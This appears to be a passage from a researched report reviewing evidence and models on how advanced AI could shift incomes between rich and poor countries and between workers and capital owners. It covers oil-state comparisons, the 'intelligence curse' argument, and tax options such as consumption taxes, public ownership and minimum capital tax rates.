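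The simulated gains are also small. If productivity in these services grows 50% faster, real income is only 2.4% higher after a century, because people spend just part of their income on them. If AI raises productivity in every industry, the gain is 19%. The model has no machines or other capital, so it cannot show how automation would divide income between workers and owners. It is a useful warning about which jobs might disappear, but it is not evidence that those jobs have already disappeared.

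### A new divergence, or cheap tools for everyone?

The UN Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) argues that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, as industrialisation did, because rich countries can do more with AI and poor ones are less able to cope with disruption. Its figures are mainly for Asia and the Pacific, where average income in Singapore is nearly 200 times that in Afghanistan. A quarter of the region's people are offline, and fewer than one in five rural residents can do a simple calculation in a spreadsheet.

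The IMF's preparedness scores and the figures on firms that use AI are both good evidence of the capability gap. According to the World Bank, Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people but only 0.6% of its data-centre capacity. Local data centres matter less than internet access, though, because a Kenyan school can use a model that runs in Europe, but about 900 million people in the region are offline.

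The claim that poorer countries are more vulnerable to automation is harder to establish. The UNDP reports that women's jobs in its sample are about twice as likely as men's to be highly exposed to automation, at 4.7% against 2.4%. But the World Bank finds that jobs in rich countries are three times as exposed as those in poorer ones. The case for greater vulnerability therefore depends on what happens after workers lose their jobs. Displaced workers in poor countries have little unemployment insurance, and many end up in informal jobs, as the Mexican evidence shows.

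The UNDP's comparison only partly matches the historical record. The UNDP describes a world with almost no income gap between regions in 1800, but Bolt and colleagues estimate that the gap was already large by 1820, and it kept widening for more than a century. A few years of data on AI could hardly confirm or rule out a similar divergence.

The World Bank makes a more hopeful case for "small AI", meaning cheap tools that do particular tasks and need little computing power or internet capacity. A farmer might use one to identify a crop disease, or a nurse to decide which patients need a doctor first. Most poor countries would gain more by adapting existing models to their own languages and needs than by trying to build the most advanced ones.

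The share of jobs that AI could make more productive is almost as high in poorer countries as in rich ones. Experiments also show that AI helps inexperienced workers most, and poorer countries have many workers with little training. The World Bank says that AI tools are already improving schools, health care and farming in Africa, but it does not estimate how much they have raised incomes.

The main risk is that people will have the tools but be unable to use them. The UNDP cites One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave cheap computers to schools in poor countries. Many of the laptops went unused because teachers weren't trained to use them and internet connections were unreliable.

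Even tools that work may raise national income only modestly. If farming produces a quarter of a country's output, half of the farms use AI advice and their output rises by 5% at no extra cost, GDP grows by about 0.6%. That would not bring the country much closer to US income, but a poor family could notice 5% more food or money from the same land.

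## Would the leading countries share the gains if workers lost bargaining power?

Established democracies would probably share some of the gains, because people who lose their jobs can still vote. But employers and governments would need workers less than they did during industrialisation, so workers would have less power to demand a share. If AI made a country much richer, a moderate tax on capital income could protect workers' incomes, provided capital owners could not easily move that income abroad.

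### How workers gained political power

Factories brought many workers together, which made it easier for them to organise, and employers lost money when they went on strike. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states also depended on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and extended schooling and political rights as a result.

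| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Unions | Legal from 1824, better protected from 1871 | Right to bargain collectively, 1935 |
| Work | Ten-hour day for women and young people in textile mills, 1847 | Federal minimum wage and overtime pay, 1938 |
| Schooling | Local boards to build schools in England and Wales, 1870 | Compulsory in Massachusetts in 1852, in every state by 1918 |
| Vote | Many working men in towns, 1867; nearly all men, 1918 | Most white men by about 1840; women, 1920 |
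| High incomes | Extra tax in the 1909 budget | Federal income tax, 1913; top rate of 94% in 1944 |

The history of voting rights in the United States doesn't fit this argument well. Most white men could vote before the country industrialised on a large scale. Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting until the 1960s even though the region's farms depended on their work, which shows that people can be needed as workers for a long time without gaining political power.

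The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson put more weight on the fear of revolt. In their theory, which *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) builds on, the rich share just enough to prevent a revolution. A promise to share is hard to believe, because the rich could break it once the danger had passed. Giving people the vote makes the promise last. The timing of British reforms fits this theory fairly well, since Parliament widened the vote in 1832 after riots and in 1867 after mass demonstrations in London.

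It is harder to show that the reforms raised wages. When British real wages began to rise quickly in the mid-nineteenth century, hardly any workers could vote and few belonged to a union. In Allen's 2009 model, investment alone explains the timing. But Irwin and colleagues cite Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that new technology makes most people better off only if it makes workers more productive and workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain.

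Demand for labour probably explains most of the long rise in average pay. Unions could win higher pay for some workers, as in the Rust Belt, but partly at other workers' expense. Politics had more effect on schooling, safety and pensions, and on how equally people shared the income. With advanced AI, governments would have to do much more, replacing wages as well as adding to them.

### The intelligence curse

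Countries rich in oil or minerals often have slow growth and bad government, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could have a similar effect everywhere. They say governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten leaders' hold on power. A government that relies on wage taxes gains from good schools, because educated people earn more. If AI companies paid most of the tax, it would lose that reason to fund schools, even if parents still wanted human teachers.

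Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. The closer a rich country's reliance on revenue from AI companies gets to those oil shares, the more seriously we should take the argument.

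Kulveit and colleagues add that governments also depend on people to enforce their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and an army can overthrow a ruler it hates. Autonomous weapons would remove that check, and AI surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it grew. Elections might continue, but officials could come to rely on AI to draft and interpret laws that few voters understood.

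Redistribution could weaken citizens' bargaining power. If they lived on government payments instead of funding the government, they could no longer threaten to withhold their work or taxes, and they would have to worry that the government would stop paying them.

Both arguments concern a world in which AI has replaced nearly all human work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while governments still needed millions of workers, those workers would keep some leverage. The comparison with oil is also a weak guide to how politicians who need votes more than revenue would behave.

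### What oil states show

Oil states are the closest existing test, because their governments can earn a lot from an industry that employs few people. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares two of them. A single autocrat ruled each from the 1970s, and both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014.

| Child deaths per 1,000 births | 1971 | 2010 |
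|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 |

Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman's rulers spent oil money on public services to reduce support for an organised movement that wanted to overthrow them. Among oil-rich countries, those that faced such a threat had secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher over the following 15 years than those that did not. Separatist movements appear to have no such effect, because better schools rarely satisfy people who want their own state.

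The resource curse is therefore far from universal. Irwin and colleagues exaggerate when they write that most people in Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog also point out that many studies overstate the harm by comparing oil states with other countries of the same GDP per head. Oil inflates GDP, so these studies compare countries that are rich only because of oil with countries that have long-established schools and hospitals.

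But if rulers share because they fear revolt, AI that made revolt impossible would remove their reason to share. Drago and Laine add that a ruler who makes concessions under threat can later withdraw them. Eibl and Hertog, however, expect welfare programmes to last, because cutting them gives the opposition a cause. Oman's experience supports this so far, since child deaths kept falling for decades after its rebellion ended in the 1970s. But Omanis could still have rebelled again, and people under an AI-equipped government might not be able to.

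Norway shared its oil income without any threat of revolution. It had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

The Norwegian state collects oil income through taxes and as a part-owner of the oil fields. For 2025, Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues* gives expected income of 373 billion kroner from taxes and 239 billion from ownership. The money goes into a fund, and the government may spend only the fund's expected return, currently about 3% a year after inflation, according to Norwegian Petroleum's *Management of revenues*. The government plans to spend 579 billion kroner from the fund in 2026, or 2.7% of its value, according to *The Revised National Budget*.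 That implies a fund of about 21 trillion kroner, close to 4 million for each resident.

Norway is good evidence that a strong democracy can share a windfall fairly, but its government has always needed its citizens' work. According to Statistics Norway, non-oil taxes averaged 42% of mainland GDP in the decade to 2019. The fund pays for only about a fifth of government spending.

### Would votes be enough?

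*How to Count AIs* (2026) responds to the fear of disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Retired people, for example, produce little that a government can tax, but they vote, and rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care. Younger voters support this spending partly because they expect to grow old, and they might support payments to displaced workers because they expect to lose their own jobs.

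Most voters would also have a direct interest in sharing AI profits. Trammell and Patel report that 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022 and about a quarter had no wealth. Taxing profits to fund equal cash payments would make most of these people richer.

Workers displaced by technology do not always vote for redistribution. According to *What is Work For?* (2026), standard theories predict that they will support parties that favour it, but compensating them has not stopped many from turning to populists. One reason may be that work gives people more than money. A government elected by angry former workers might tax AI companies heavily, or it might blame immigrants instead.

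Voters' best protection may be to secure rights while employers still need them, because existing rights are harder to remove than new ones are to win, as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of the vote suggests. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine argue that even good institutions would not be stable on their own, and that people should build technology that keeps them economically useful. That would help only while such technology could compete with full automation.

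### What could governments tax or give away?

Governments now rely heavily on taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that the most such taxes can raise shrinks towards zero as labour's share of income falls. Irwin and colleagues give the formula:

highest wage-tax revenue ÷ GDP = labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)

Here ε measures how much less people work when they keep less of their pay. If ε is 0.5, wage taxes can raise at most 46% of GDP when the labour share is 60%, 26% when it is 30%, and under 10% when it is 10%. As the labour share fell, a government would need other sources of revenue while more people needed its help.

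| Instrument | What it does | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Capital tax | Takes part of profits, interest and rent | Owners move abroad or invest less |
| Consumption tax | Takes part of what people spend | Owners reinvest almost everything |
| Public ownership | Pays dividends from AI companies to everyone | People sell their shares, or the stakes are too small |
| Equal cash payments | Give everyone the same amount | Payments do not grow with the economy, or their funding dries up |
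| Tax on AI use | Adds a percentage to the price of AI services | AI becomes very cheap, or people run it on their own computers |

Korinek and Lockwood favour consumption taxes as long as people remain the main consumers. An owner who builds another factory pays nothing until they spend the profits, so the tax does not discourage investment. The tax takes a larger share of income from poor people, because they spend more of what they earn, but cash payments can more than make up for this. For example, if people spend $60,000 a year on average, a 25% tax would fund a yearly payment of $15,000 to each person. Someone who spends $20,000 would pay $5,000 in tax and gain $10,000 overall, while someone who spends $200,000 would pay $50,000 and lose $35,000 overall.

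Consumption taxes would raise too little if AI systems used most of what they produced to build more AI. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the machines themselves. In their simplest model, the best rate is about 4% of the machines' value each year, because people value income a year from now about 4% less than income today. A higher rate would give people more to spend at first but leave less capital to tax later.

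Governments can tax rents heavily at any stage without discouraging investment, because companies would stay in business without the rents. In practice, officials struggle to tell rents from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded.

Public ownership works best if it begins before AI companies become extremely valuable. A government could buy shares through a fund like Norway's, or give every resident a stake, which economists call universal basic capital. Companies could also promise to share exceptional profits, but such promises are weak. Drago and Laine note that OpenAI was set up to pass on profits above a set limit, but by 2025 was changing its structure to remove that limit.

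A government could instead try to protect jobs by taxing automation until it stopped. In one simulation from *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), this supports the incomes of exposed workers but cuts total consumption by 15% and capital by 39%. Removing existing tax advantages for machines would do less damage. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) argues that the American system favours capital over labour, so some firms automate work that people could do at a lower true cost.

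### Three stages of automation

In September 2026 Growiec and colleagues used their model to compare these policies at three stages of automation. Physical capital in the table includes robots and computer chips.

| Stage | Who receives the income in the long run |
|---|---|
| AI is a tool for people | Workers and owners of physical capital |
| AI does some essential tasks alone | The same, after a longer period of high AI profits |
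| AI does every essential task | Almost entirely owners of physical capital |

The share of income that goes to AI software eventually shrinks at every stage. Companies can copy software almost without limit, so either human work or hardware becomes the scarce input and earns most of the income. A tax on AI use can therefore reduce inequality at first, but it does little later.

Universal basic capital reduces inequality at all three stages because it spreads ownership as well as income. People must not be able to sell their shares, or the rich would soon own them. A capital tax that funds equal cash payments also reduces income inequality at every stage, but the owners keep their companies and can still lobby for lower payments. Taxes on consumption, land and energy have weaker effects because they fall less directly on the owners of the scarce machines.

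Growiec and colleagues also consider a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to auction permits for building robots and chips and distribute the proceeds to citizens. Permit fees would be harder for owners to avoid than a profit tax, because owners would have to pay before they built anything.

The model gives only the direction of each effect, and it assumes that income roughly follows what each input contributes to production. If a few companies kept a monopoly on the best AI, their profits might not shrink, and a tax on AI use could remain valuable. Growiec and colleagues prefer public ownership to consumption taxes partly because they ask what reduces inequality most, while Korinek and Lockwood also consider the harm to investment.

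### How high would the tax have to be?

Suppose a country produces 100 and its workers earn 60. AI then doubles output to 200, and a tax on capital income tops up what workers earn:

tax rate = (workers' target income − wages) ÷ capital income

| Labour share | Wages | Capital income | Tax to keep workers' income at 60 | Tax to keep it at 60% of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60 | 140 | 0% | 43% |
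| 10% | 20 | 180 | 22% | 56% |

If output doubles while the labour share halves, workers earn as much as before without any redistribution. If the share instead falls to 10%, a 22% tax is needed to keep their income unchanged. For their income to double along with output, the tax rate would have to be 43% in the first case and 56% in the second.

Growth makes a large difference. If output stayed at 100, the country would need the same 43% and 56% just to keep workers' income at 60. Any government would therefore find it hardest to protect workers' income if AI replaced many workers but added little to output.

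The rates come on top of existing taxes and assume that owners do not respond to them. If half of capital income escaped the tax, the 22% rate would have to rise to 44%. It would also have to double if half of capital income were needed to replace worn-out machines and the government exempted that half to avoid shrinking the capital stock.

### Why governments undercut one another

Suppose two countries each have machines that earn $100 billion a year, and both tax this income at 22%. One cuts its rate to 15%, and half of the other country's machines move there.

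| | First country collects | Second country collects |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 22% | $22 billion | $22 billion |
| First cuts to 15% | $22.5 billion | $11 billion |
| Both charge 15% | $15 billion | $15 billion |

The second country does better by matching the cut, which leaves both with about a third less than they had at the start. Each then has a reason to cut again. Fully automated factories would make this worse, because they could move more easily.

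An agreement on minimum tax rates would help. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax, but in June 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American-owned companies from the main rules. Even without exemptions, 15% would be too low to raise the money in the example.

Governments can also tax things that are hard to move, such as land and consumer spending, which is taxed where customers live. One proposal for universal basic capital would base each company's contribution on its sales in the country, so moving its headquarters would not reduce what it owes.

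Taxes on AI use also apply where the customers are, so a country without AI companies could collect them. But a 10% tax in Kenya might take little from foreign shareholders. If several AI companies competed and charged close to their costs, Kenyan customers would pay the tax through higher prices, and the money would only move from Kenyans to their own government. A monopoly might absorb part of the tax to keep its customers, and Kenya would receive some of its profit.

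For larger sums, poor countries would depend on other countries' voters. A Bangladeshi who loses a job to AI cannot vote against the American government, as an American who loses one can. Rich countries typically spend about a fifth of GDP on social programmes at home and less than half a per cent of national income on foreign aid. In the example where labour's share falls to 10%, sending 5% of output abroad would raise the tax on capital income from 22% to 28%. The country could afford this, but it would be giving away more than ten times the share of income that rich countries typically give now.
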